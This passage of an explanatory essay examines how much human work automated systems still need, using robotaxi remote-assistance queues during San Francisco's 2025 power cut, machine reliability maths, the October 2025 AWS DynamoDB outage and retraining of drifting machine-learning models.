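Staffing became a public issue in November 2023, when the New York Times reported on Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, which has since closed. The newspaper said that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Some readers concluded that the cars were under remote control. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that helpers assisted the cars 2–4% of the time, and the company said it had about one helper for every 15 to 20 cars.

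These figures are broadly consistent. The figure of 1.5 workers counted staff across the whole operation, not just the helpers. If a car averages 12 mph in city traffic, it takes 20 minutes to drive four miles. Getting help for 3% of that time would mean 36 seconds, which is close to half a minute's help every four miles. At 3%, one helper could in principle serve 33 such cars. Cruise's ratio left about half of each helper's time free.

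The general rule is that workload equals requests per hour multiplied by hours per request. The result is the average number of helpers who are busy at once. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once every two hours, with answers that take 30 seconds. The fleet sends 500 requests an hour, and each takes 1/120 of an hour:

500 × 1/120 ≈ 4.2 helpers

Five helpers could just about do this work, but many cars would have to wait because requests don't arrive at even intervals. The chance of a wait can be calculated with a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. If requests arrive independently and at random, and answer times vary as the formula assumes, about 62% of requests to five helpers would wait. The average wait would be 22 seconds, counting requests that are answered immediately. Ten helpers would be enough, since only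 about 1% of requests would then wait at all.

Now suppose something unusual happens across the city, so each car asks for help every five minutes and each answer takes a minute. The fleet then sends 12,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 200 helpers busy. Ten helpers can answer only 600 an hour, so the queue grows by 11,400 an hour. The workload is 48 times as large as before, because each car sends 24 times as many requests and each request takes twice as long to answer.

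If each waiting car had only one open request, the queue's growth would slow, because most of the fleet would be in it within several minutes. Ten helpers need 100 minutes to help 1,000 cars, so each car would drive for five minutes and then wait for about 95. A service that comfortably handled an ordinary day would practically stop, even with all its cars working and the same number of helpers.

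Waymo's remote helpers can assist only a small share of its cars at once, but they could still be giving help often. Human Progress, an advocacy site, argues that if 70 people can cover 3,000 vehicles, the cars must handle the vast majority of situations alone. This is true as a share of time, because 70 helpers who deal with one car each can assist at most 2.3% of the fleet at any moment. However, Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 helpers working without pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate is surely lower, since no sensible company keeps its helpers constantly busy, but we can't work out how much lower from the staffing figures alone.

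Ratios set by law are even harder to interpret. Human Progress also says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, but have since loosened the rule. It attributes the old ratio partly to worries about taxi drivers' jobs, so the ratio wasn't based only on how often the cars needed help.

When its queue of requests grows, a company can add helpers, shorten the answers or reduce the number of requests. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and can bring in more, move work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking cars off the road is the most reliable option if done early enough, because a car no longer needs remote help once it reaches the depot.

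### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. The outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area and returned its cars to their depots in waves.

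Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars managed well at first, but that requests built up towards evening and some cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Those cars had a person in the loop in the strict sense.

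Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops, each lasting two minutes or more according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED and the city's transport authority, SFCTA, must be counting stops when they both write of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, since many cars stopped more than once.

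SFCTA reports that one stopped car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. One city employee spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and firefighters or other emergency workers moved two more.

Waymo's account broadly matches the example of the invented fleet. A power cut led many cars to request help at once, responses slowed, and cars stopped in the road. Erlang's formula would not have predicted this, because it assumes that cars request help independently of one another. The power cut broke that assumption by affecting every car in the area together.

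The published figure of 7,000 junctions, spread evenly over eleven hours, comes to about 640 an hour. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, the requests would have kept only about 11 helpers busy, well below 70. Waymo would have needed more than 70 only if nearly all the requests had arrived within an hour or two, or if each had taken much longer than a minute. Some helpers may also have lacked the right certificate, or many may have been busy with other cities. Waymo has not published the hourly requests or waiting times that would show which of these happened. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company was withholding even the number of stalled cars.

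Another explanation, which Smith labels as speculation, is that a company may sort and assign requests so badly that delays build up beyond what a shortage of helpers would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others that night, so helpers may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car separately. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

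Waymo's remedies address several of these possibilities. It gave the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively", which reduces requests for help. It also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first, but did not tell the city how many people it had added. An earthquake might be a harder test because it could break the mobile connections as well as the traffic lights, leaving cars unable to reach the extra helpers. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

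### Whether the exceptions run out

Software can learn to deal with dark traffic lights, and then helpers no longer need to answer questions about them. If software learned to deal with every kind of question, helpers would eventually have nothing to do. Two ideas from the study of complex systems suggest that some kinds will always need a helper.

One way to explain why driverless cars need remote help is the *law of requisite variety*, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. If a controller faces *D* different disturbances and has *R* different responses, and if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, then the number of outcomes is at least *D*/*R*. A car that meets twelve kinds of blocked lane and knows three manoeuvres will therefore end up with at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the car needs twelve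 manoeuvres, and a remote helper can supply the ones its software lacks.

The other comes from David Woods, who argues that people use each improvement to make a system do more, until it is again working at its limits. He calls this the *law of stretched systems*. Waymo's growth looks like an example. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company was in 15 US cities by August 2026, and that its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

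Some of these situations have little to do with driving. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask whether he was all right. A human taxi driver would have woken him. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that a Waymo car in San Diego stopped on tram tracks just as the barriers came down, then reversed through one of them to get clear.

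However, neither law shows that the amount of human help must stay high. Ashby's bound assumes that different disturbances need different responses, but one response often works for many. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path doesn't need separate rules for sofas, ladders and fallen branches. Woods's law describes what people tend to do with an improvement, but a company could decide to stop expanding.

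Cars also appear to need less help as they improve. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that it expected them to keep falling. The company gave no figures and has an interest in making this claim, but its staffing would be hard to explain if requests had grown as fast as its mileage.

Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, after its cars improved at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions over a given distance rose or fell. For example, if Motional had 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, about 90 would have involved obstacles. The total over the same distance would now be about 11 if the other ten stayed the same, or 1,500 if the obstacle cases stayed at 90 and everything else grew.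 The improvements Motional describes make a fall much more likely.

The total number of help requests can rise even as requests per mile fall, because the total also depends on how far the fleet drives. Suppose a fleet drives a combined 10,000 miles each hour and needs help once every 10 miles, which makes 1,000 requests an hour. If a few years later it needs help only once every 40 miles but drives 50,000 miles each hour, that makes 1,250 requests an hour.

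The remaining requests may also be harder, since engineers tend to automate the easy ones first, often by retraining the software on recorded drives. If answers in this fleet now take a minute instead of 30 seconds, the workload rises from about 8 helpers to about 21, which is still half as many helpers per mile. If the request rate fell faster than the mileage grew, the total number of helpers would shrink too. Neither law predicts which will happen, but the power cut is a warning against planning for the average. Even if ordinary requests nearly disappeared, the company would still need enough people, or enough ways to do without them, for the day when most of its cars request help at once.

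A fall in requests isn't always an improvement, because a car asks for help only when it detects that it is unsure. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars to update their software for closed freeway lanes and for junctions where people direct the traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the rolling road block that one of the cars tried to pass on a California freeway before the Highway Patrol held it back. In a rolling road block, a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan had never heard of this when he first encountered one, but he guessed what the officer wanted and stayed back. A car that mistakes a closed road for an open one has no reason to ask for help, so its mistake doesn't add to the number of requests per mile.

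## Maintenance and repair of machines and software

A driverless taxi that never needed remote advice would still need people to repair it when a tyre burst or a computer failed. The car may detect the fault and pull over safely, but its software can't mend a broken part by changing the car's speed or route.

A program may run for years before an unusual combination of events exposes a mistake its programmers made at the start. Somebody then has to find and correct the mistake. Code doesn't wear out as tyres do, but a learned model can lose accuracy as the world changes.

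### How long a machine lasts without repair

Engineers describe a machine's reliability with two averages. The *mean time between failures* (MTBF) is its running time between breakdowns. The *mean time to repair* (MTTR) is how long it stays out of service after a breakdown, including any wait for a mechanic or a spare part.

Suppose a machine has an MTBF of 500 hours and an MTTR of 5 hours. If people repair it after every breakdown, it alternates between running for about 500 hours and standing idle for about 5. The share of time it spends in service is its *availability*:

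availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR) = 500 / 505 ≈ 99%

If nobody repairs the machine, it stops for good at the first failure. The useful figure is then the chance that it is still working after *t* hours:

chance of still working at time *t* = exp(−*t* / MTBF)

exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. The machine has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in any given hour, so it has a 99.8% chance of getting through it. Its chance of getting through 500 hours in a row is 0.998 to the power 500, or about 37%. The formula gives exp(−1), which is also about 37%. The chance of reaching 1,500 hours is exp(−3), or about 5%.

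Mechanics keep this machine in service 99% of the time. If it runs day and night without them, it has an even chance of failing within about two weeks. Most such machines fail before the 500-hour average because a few last much longer and pull the average up.

The exponential formula assumes a constant failure rate, which means a machine that has run for 1,000 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This is often reasonable for electronics that fail at random, but not for brake pads, which rarely fail when new and eventually wear out. The availability formula doesn't need this assumption, because over a long period only its two averages matter.

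Faster repair and sturdier design can have the same effect on availability. Halving the repair time from 5 hours to 2.5 raises availability from 99.0% to 99.5%, and so does doubling the mean time between failures (MTBF) from 500 hours to 1,000. High availability may therefore depend as much on the mechanics' work as on the machine's reliability. But faster repair doesn't help if nobody can reach the machine, whereas doubling the MTBF raises its chance of running for 500 hours without failing from 37% to 61%.

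### Depots and ground crews

The same averages give a rough estimate of how many technicians a taxi fleet needs. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 16 hours a day with the MTBF and MTTR above, would drive 16,000 hours and have 32 breakdowns a day. If each repair takes one technician five hours, the fleet needs 160 hours of repair work a day, or 20 technicians on eight-hour shifts.

If these technicians stopped work, about 3% of the cars would be out of service by the end of the first day, about 20% after a week, and more than 60% after a month.

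Depots also have to keep the cars clean. The anonymous contractor whom Reist interviewed about Waymo's San Francisco depots had found human faeces in the back seat, and worse. A filthy cabin takes a car out of passenger service even though it can still drive. Mud on the sensors can affect how it drives, so a person or machine has to inspect them. Charging is more urgent still, because an electric taxi will stop within a day or so unless a person or a machine at the depot plugs it in.

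At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people work with automation, said that businesses saw automation as a way to cut costs but were not considering that robots would break and need maintenance. She suggested that cab drivers might become robot maintainers. Robotaxi companies have since had to staff their depots, so her criticism applies less to them now, although their maintenance jobs will not necessarily go to former drivers.

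Military drones are a well-known example of aircraft that need a large crew even with no one on board. Tennant and Stilgoe cite another author's figure of 168 people to keep an "unmanned" Predator in the air for 24 hours. If they all worked eight-hour shifts, about 56 would be on duty at any moment. But the figure is second-hand and isn't broken down by job, so we can't tell from it how many people repair the aircraft. Some must be flying it, since a Predator has a remote pilot. We also can't tell how many jobs were created by taking the pilot out of the aircraft, because aircraft with a pilot on board need ground crews too.

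### Ships and factories without people on hand

Some engineers have tried to build machines that run for long periods without repair. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the No Manning Required Ship programme, or NOMARS. Its first ship, the USX-1 Defiant, is 180 feet long and has no provision for anyone aboard at sea. According to Naval News' *DARPA Releases First Official Video of NOMARS USX-1 Defiant USV* (2025), the agency designed the ship to operate for up to a year without human intervention. Leaving out the crew also saves space. Greg Avicola, the programme's manager, said at the ship's christening there were "no human passageways to worry about", according to Army Recognition.

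Under the exponential formula, the ship as a whole needs an MTBF of about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, to have a 90% chance of lasting a year (8,760 hours) without a failure that ends the voyage. If the voyage depended on 20 separate systems and ended when any one of them failed, each system would need an MTBF of about 190 years.

Spare equipment makes the problem easier. If an engine has a 37% chance of lasting the voyage, a ship that can run on either of two such engines has a 60% chance of finishing with at least one working. This assumes the engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel could stop both.

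The sea trials have shown that Defiant can do several jobs without a crew. DARPA reports that it reached close to 20 knots, entered and left harbours, and docked several times using its autonomy system. It also took on water from another vessel, with nobody aboard, to rehearse refuelling. In an equipment test before Defiant was finished, DARPA deployed and connected a refuelling probe without human help on the receiving vessel.

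We can learn little about the ship's endurance from these results. DARPA had planned to send it on a demonstration lasting several months in spring 2025, but it didn't reach the Pacific for its extended trial until early September, according to MilitaryLeak's *USX-1 Defiant Begins Extended At-Sea Demonstration Under US Navy NOMARS Program* (2025). Naval Technology reports that engineers then made changes over the winter to improve its robustness, and that it returned to the water in February 2026 for final acceptance trials. The ship therefore can't have spent a year at sea between September and February. DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026) places it off Long Beach in March, testing improvements to its autonomy and control software.

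Much of the human work has moved ashore or to other vessels. DARPA (2025) gave Defiant a simple hull so that nearly any port, or a small yard that usually works on yachts and tugs, could maintain it. Navy sailors took part in its trials, and Navy units supplied people for the earlier refuelling test. With no crew aboard to repair a leaking pump, Defiant has to keep operating with the leak until it reaches people who can fix it.

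Factories can use the same approach for shorter periods, which manufacturers call "lights-out" production because machines can work in the dark. A workshop's staff might load metal and fit fresh cutting tools before they leave at 5 p.m., then return at 9 a.m. A machine with an MTBF of 500 hours has a 97% chance of running through those 16 hours. If ten such machines form a line that stops when any one of them fails, the chance falls to 73%. The same line has a 28% chance of running through a 64-hour weekend.

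The owner could run the line unattended on weeknights and bring someone in on Saturday. Some of the night shift's work has moved to the day shift, which now loads enough metal for both and does the repairs. Cummings suggested that mobile-phone factories might one day be fully automated, with people brought in only when a problem arose. She thought full automation would suit predictable tasks, but that people would have to stay in the loop where uncertainty was likely.

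### How people repair software they cannot see

Nobody can look directly at a running program the way a mechanic can look at a worn brake pad. Richard Cook built his account of software operations around this difference. He drew a line between people and software, made up of the screens, keyboards and other devices through which people observe and change the software. People and their organisations are above the line, while the code, the tools that test and release it, and the computers it runs on are below.

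Suppose customers of an online shop start seeing error messages. An engineer looks at a graph of failed requests and guesses that a database has run out of space. She types a command to give it more, then checks whether the failures stop. She never sees the database itself. She works from a mental model of the system, which she has built from displays like this one and from earlier failures.

An engineer's model of a software system is always somewhat wrong, because her colleagues keep changing the software. David Woods argues that as a system grows more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. Engineers therefore often have to combine what several of them know to diagnose a fault. In Cook's account, engineers also learn from failures where their models are wrong, and the people who repair the software often wrote it. If Cook is right, engineers who left for six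 months would come back less able to repair the system, even if they had forgotten nothing.

Cook also asked how long a web company's systems would keep working if everyone who looked after them suddenly stopped, which applies the withdrawal test to the whole staff. He did not give a time, but he wrote that many companies have problems that need intervention several times a week, and some several times a day. This is an expert's estimate, not a measurement. It probably overstates how often the systems would fail without staff, because engineers cause some failures by changing the software, and those changes would stop if they left. The systems would still face full disks, expired security certificates and new attacks, so they would probably decline gradually rather than fail at once.

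In 2019, before AI agents could take on some of the diagnosis and repair, Cook saw no sign that people's role was shrinking.

### Software that manages itself

IBM had proposed a way to reduce this work nearly two decades earlier. In 2001 it warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for even skilled staff to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes the systems IBM proposed in response, which would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves according to goals set by administrators. The word "autonomic" comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort.

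Each part of the system would have an *autonomic manager*, a program that runs a repeated cycle. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, describe its four phases, which a website that adds computers when traffic rises can illustrate:

1. **Monitor.** The manager collects data, such as how long the site takes to respond.
2. **Analyse.** It compares the response time with a limit, say half a second, to determine whether anything has to change.
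3. **Plan.** It works out a change, such as adding two computers.
4. **Execute.** It starts the computers, and the cycle begins again.

All four phases draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. The cycle is a control loop like the thermostat's, but it controls software and can run without an administrator. Cleland-Huang and colleagues object that it has no explicit place for people. They propose additions that would, for example, show people what the machine plans to do and request their help when its confidence is low.

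Kephart and Chess's example of self-healing still includes a person. An accounting system installs five new software modules, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses log files and a map of the modules' dependencies to identify which one caused the trouble. It sends a report to a software developer, who corrects the code.

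In this example, the automation restores the service but leaves the fault for the developer to repair. Without the developer, the company could run the old version indefinitely but would never get the upgrade. Elsewhere, Kephart and Chess let the system install a known fix by itself and alert a programmer only if there is none, so the programmer works only on faults that nobody has solved before.

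People would also continue to set the goals. Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to greatly reduce human errors but to magnify the consequences of any mistake in specifying those goals. A wrong policy could affect every computer under automatic control, whereas an administrator who sets one computer's limit wrongly affects only that computer.

Some hardware was already very reliable. IBM's zSeries servers, for example, had a mean time to failure of several decades. A large data centre would still need repairs even with servers this reliable. If the mean is 30 years, one server has a 97% chance of getting through a year without failing, but a centre with 1,000 of them can expect a failure about every 11 days. Its software has to move work off failed machines, and someone eventually has to replace them.

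### What practitioners want from automation

Many companies now use parts of this idea. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues surveyed people who build and run software and received 184 replies. Of these respondents, 100 had worked with systems that adapt themselves, most often by adding or removing computing capacity as demand changed. Only 19 of the 100 described most of their solutions as fully automated, while 31 said semi-automated, 47 said a mixture, and one chose "other" and wrote "fully-automated till first incident."

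When asked how they ensured that they could trust these systems, practitioners mentioned extensive testing 58 times in 91 usable answers, monitoring with alerts 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. They mentioned formal verification only three times, although academics in the field had studied it heavily. Some respondents treated supervision as temporary, and one wrote of "human supervision until confident".

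Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues used an earlier batch of responses to the same survey in a companion paper, *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022). They conclude that practitioners want people on the loop, supervising the automation, rather than in it. If the system had to consult someone about every change, that person would become a bottleneck.

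Practitioners want more automation as well as supervision. When asked what opportunities companies had missed, they mentioned autonomous operation 37 times and human involvement only seven times. The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Wanting both still makes sense, since someone who wants a machine to do more work unaided has more reason to want a way to stop it.

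Three-quarters of the practitioners who had worked with these systems at least sometimes had difficulty building or maintaining them. One warned that "a sequence of perfectly acceptable self-adaptive automatic actions" could cause an outage worse than the original problem. A failure at Amazon in 2025 happened in much this way.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, databases and other services to companies. Its database service, DynamoDB, depends on DNS, the internet's directory for converting names into numerical addresses. Automation updates the service's hundreds of thousands of DNS records as equipment is added or fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this automation removed the database's main address in northern Virginia on the night of October 19.

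A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan for directing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect, so that the others could continue if one failed. The outage began when two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then met unusually long delays while applying it.
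2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the database's main address and replaced the newer plan with its own old one. Its earlier check was now out of date and did not prevent this.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up, which deleted very old plans, including the one that had just gone into use.

The database's main address now had no numerical addresses behind it, so programs could not connect. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented any of the three Enactors from applying another plan. AWS says the situation "ultimately required manual operator intervention to correct".

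The database failed at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. The failure had damaged part of what Cook calls the line, through which they worked. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25, but other services had developed problems of their own.

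| Problem | Engineers' response | Time of recovery or intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The database's main address was empty | Restored the DNS information | 2:25 a.m. |
| Software that manages physical servers was overwhelmed by its backlog | Limited new work and restarted selected machines | 5:28 a.m. |
| Automatic health checks were removing working equipment from service | Switched off the automatic removal | 9:36 a.m. |
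| New virtual computers had to wait for network settings | Reduced the load on the network software | 10:36 a.m. |

The server backlog resembled the queue of robotaxis during San Francisco's power cut. AWS's management software has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a temporary claim on it, called a lease. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before finding one that worked.

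The health checks failed because automation was putting new virtual computers into service before their network connections were ready. These computers failed one check and passed the next, so the system repeatedly removed equipment and brought it back, even when it was working properly. Engineers restored service by turning off some of the automation.

The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although virtual computers that were already running kept working. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the disruption also made the messaging service Signal unavailable for hours.

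AWS needed its engineers to recover the database that night because none of the Enactors could apply a new plan. But it also couldn't easily run the service without the automation, since people would struggle to keep hundreds of thousands of records up to date by hand. One outage is poor evidence of how often the automation needs help. AWS says the automation can recover from a wide variety of problems, and a company has little reason to publish a long report on a fault that its software fixed in seconds.

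AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to limit how much equipment a failed health check could remove, and to test the recovery of its server-management software at scale. These changes should let the software handle more of the faults that engineers handled that night, but engineers first had to work out what had gone wrong.

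## Correcting a learned model as the world changes

Amazon's outage came from a flaw in how its programs worked together. A learned model can begin to fail without such a flaw, because the world has changed since it was trained. A bank's fraud filter, for example, learns from past card payments which combinations of amount, shop and time tend to be fraudulent. If thieves switch from buying televisions to buying gift cards, the filter will keep blocking payments for televisions and letting through payments for gift cards.

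The bank can keep up by retraining the filter on recent payments. In an *adaptive machine learning system*, people or programs repeatedly update the model like this, using data gathered in use. Many recommenders and advertising systems are adaptive. Makers of aircraft, trains and cars have been more cautious. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, considered only models that finish learning before they enter service. Such a model stays the same after an inspector approves it, which is an advantage until its surroundings change.

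### What can change

Drift is a change in the data a model receives after training, or in what those data mean. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which probability changes. Here *x* is the input, such as the details of a payment, and *y* is the outcome, fraud or no fraud.

- In *covariate drift*, the inputs change. P(*x*) is different, but P(*y* | *x*), the chance of each outcome given the input, stays the same. A bank that starts offering cards to students will see more small online payments, each as likely to be fraudulent as such payments always were.
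- In *label shift*, P(*y*) changes, so an outcome becomes more or less common. Fraud of every kind might become rarer after the police break up a gang.
- In *real concept drift*, P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input has a different meaning. Buying ten gift cards at once used to suggest a generous employer and now suggests a thief.

Faulty data can look like drift. Suppose a shop's new till reports amounts in cents instead of dollars, so its payments appear a hundred times larger although customers are behaving as before. Retraining repairs a model after real concept drift, but retraining on these amounts would teach the model the till's mistake. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that corrupted data and real drift can look alike to a program that monitors only the error rate. An engineer can call the shop to find out which has occurred.

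### The same model with fewer frauds

Label shift can make a model much less useful even if it handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose a fraud filter flags 90% of fraudulent payments (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95% of honest ones (its *specificity*). The table shows its results on 10,000 payments at two rates of fraud, both unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple.

| | 10% of payments are fraudulent | 1% of payments are fraudulent |
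|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Honest payments flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Total alarms | 1,350 | 585 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but there is much less fraud to find. If *p* is the share of cases that are positive, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then:

share of alarms that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

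A manager who looked only at the filter's overall accuracy would miss the problem. The filter handles 94.5% of payments correctly when fraud is common and 94.95% when fraud is rare, so its accuracy improves slightly even though the staff who investigate alarms would then spend most of the day on honest customers.

The kinds of drift can overlap. In the example, the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent has fallen from 67% to 15%, so the relation between input and outcome has changed as well.

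The bank could respond by raising the score at which the filter flags a payment. Suppose this lowers the sensitivity to 70% and increases the specificity to 99.5%. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, the filter then flags about 120 payments, of which 70 are frauds, but it misses 30 frauds instead of 10. Software can find the threshold for any chosen balance between missed frauds and false alarms, but someone at the bank has to decide how many honest customers it may inconvenience to stop one more theft.

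### How quickly models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models do when nobody retrains them. They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and tried four common kinds of model on each, which made 128 pairs. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a later one. They then compared its errors:

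relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training

A relative error of 2 means the average squared error has doubled. Quality declined with age in 91% of the pairs. That figure includes both gradual declines and sudden failures, and it comes from replayed records rather than working systems.

Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, because models declined even on data without abrupt changes. This seems too strong, since the relation between inputs and outcomes could still have changed slowly in those data. They have better evidence from a single dataset, on which a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Choosing a model that stays accurate for longer may therefore avoid a good deal of retraining.

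Language models can also perform unevenly over time. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes models trained on radiology reports from 2017 and tested on reports from 2018 to 2022. The patients' ages, the share with fractures and the vocabulary of the reports all shifted. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of fractures found with the share of alarms that are correct. With standard training, one small model's F1 score averaged 0.615 across 90-day periods, with a standard deviation of 0.100, so a good score in one period did not reliably predict a good score in the next. A different training method raised the average to 0.750 and reduced the variation, without any later updates.

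Recommendation models can become outdated within an hour. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) compares a model updated automatically every ten minutes with one left unchanged for an hour. The unchanged model's AUC was 0.19% to 2.24% lower, depending on the dataset. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random item the user clicked above a random item the user didn't.

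These losses show how much the updates help, but software makes the updates, so we can't infer from them how much the engineers contribute. To apply the withdrawal test to the engineers, we would have to leave the automatic updating running without them and see what eventually went wrong.

### The updating cycle

Updating a fraud filter takes several steps, and people make choices at each of them even if software does nearly all the work.

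| Step | What software can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Log data | Store each payment and its score | What to record and how long to keep it |
| Obtain outcomes | Match customers' reports of fraud to payments | What counts as fraud and how long to wait for a report |
| Retrain | Fit a new model to recent payments | How often to do it and which data to leave out |
| Test | Compare the old and new models on payments kept out of training | Which errors and which customers matter most |
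| Release | Give the new model a small share of payments, then more | How much risk to accept at each stage |
| Monitor | Track alarms, errors and missing data | Which changes should wake somebody up |
| Roll back | Restore the old model when a limit is crossed | Where to set the limit, and what to do if the old model is failing too |

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who did this work, for 45 to 75 minutes each. The engineers worked in fields such as banking, advertising and driverless cars, at companies with fewer than 100 employees and at others with thousands. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports that the main themes had emerged by the sixteenth interview, so the study probably covers the usual practices. But 18 people are too few to show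 how common each practice is.

Some outcomes arrive much later than others. An engineer in finance said that feedback came at least two weeks late and sometimes never came. Another spent two to three years building a process in which people labelled live data. Engineers who had worked on recommenders didn't have this problem, because a user clicks on a suggestion or dismisses it almost at once.

The engineers' companies retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and none of the engineers reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One team's training took three or four hours, so the team started each run when the last one finished. Software may be able to time retraining better. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), a program learned when to update a model and when to wait, and it outperformed fixed schedules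 and other simple rules even when outcomes arrived late.

Before release, some teams run a new model in *shadow mode*, in which it makes live predictions that no user sees. This works for a fraud filter but not for a recommender, because nobody can click on a hidden suggestion. For recommenders, companies instead use A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the results.

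People pay far more attention to a new design than to a routine update. The online shop Shopee updates its product-ranking model daily with new data. When its engineers wanted to replace the model's design, according to *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026), they trained the replacement for a month and a half, then tested each version on over ten million users for two weeks. Sales per user were 1.75% higher with the new design. The engineers also used human evaluation to check that search results had not become less relevant. After the release, they went back to the old design for a week, which lowered sales by 1.21%. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a smaller trial, with seven days of training before a seven-day test on 1% of traffic. Such trials are expensive partly because a recommender normally inherits its settings from earlier versions,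 as *DIET* (2026) explains, so a fair test of a new design usually means retraining it on a long history of users' behaviour.

### Alarms, connections and rollback

Monitoring can produce so many alarms that engineers stop responding to them. If software watches 100 columns of data and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 63%. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues said "you typically ignore most alerts" and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. That engineer could remember only one alert in years that was worth getting up for at night. Another engineer's company had built a model to identify alerts that people usually ignored.

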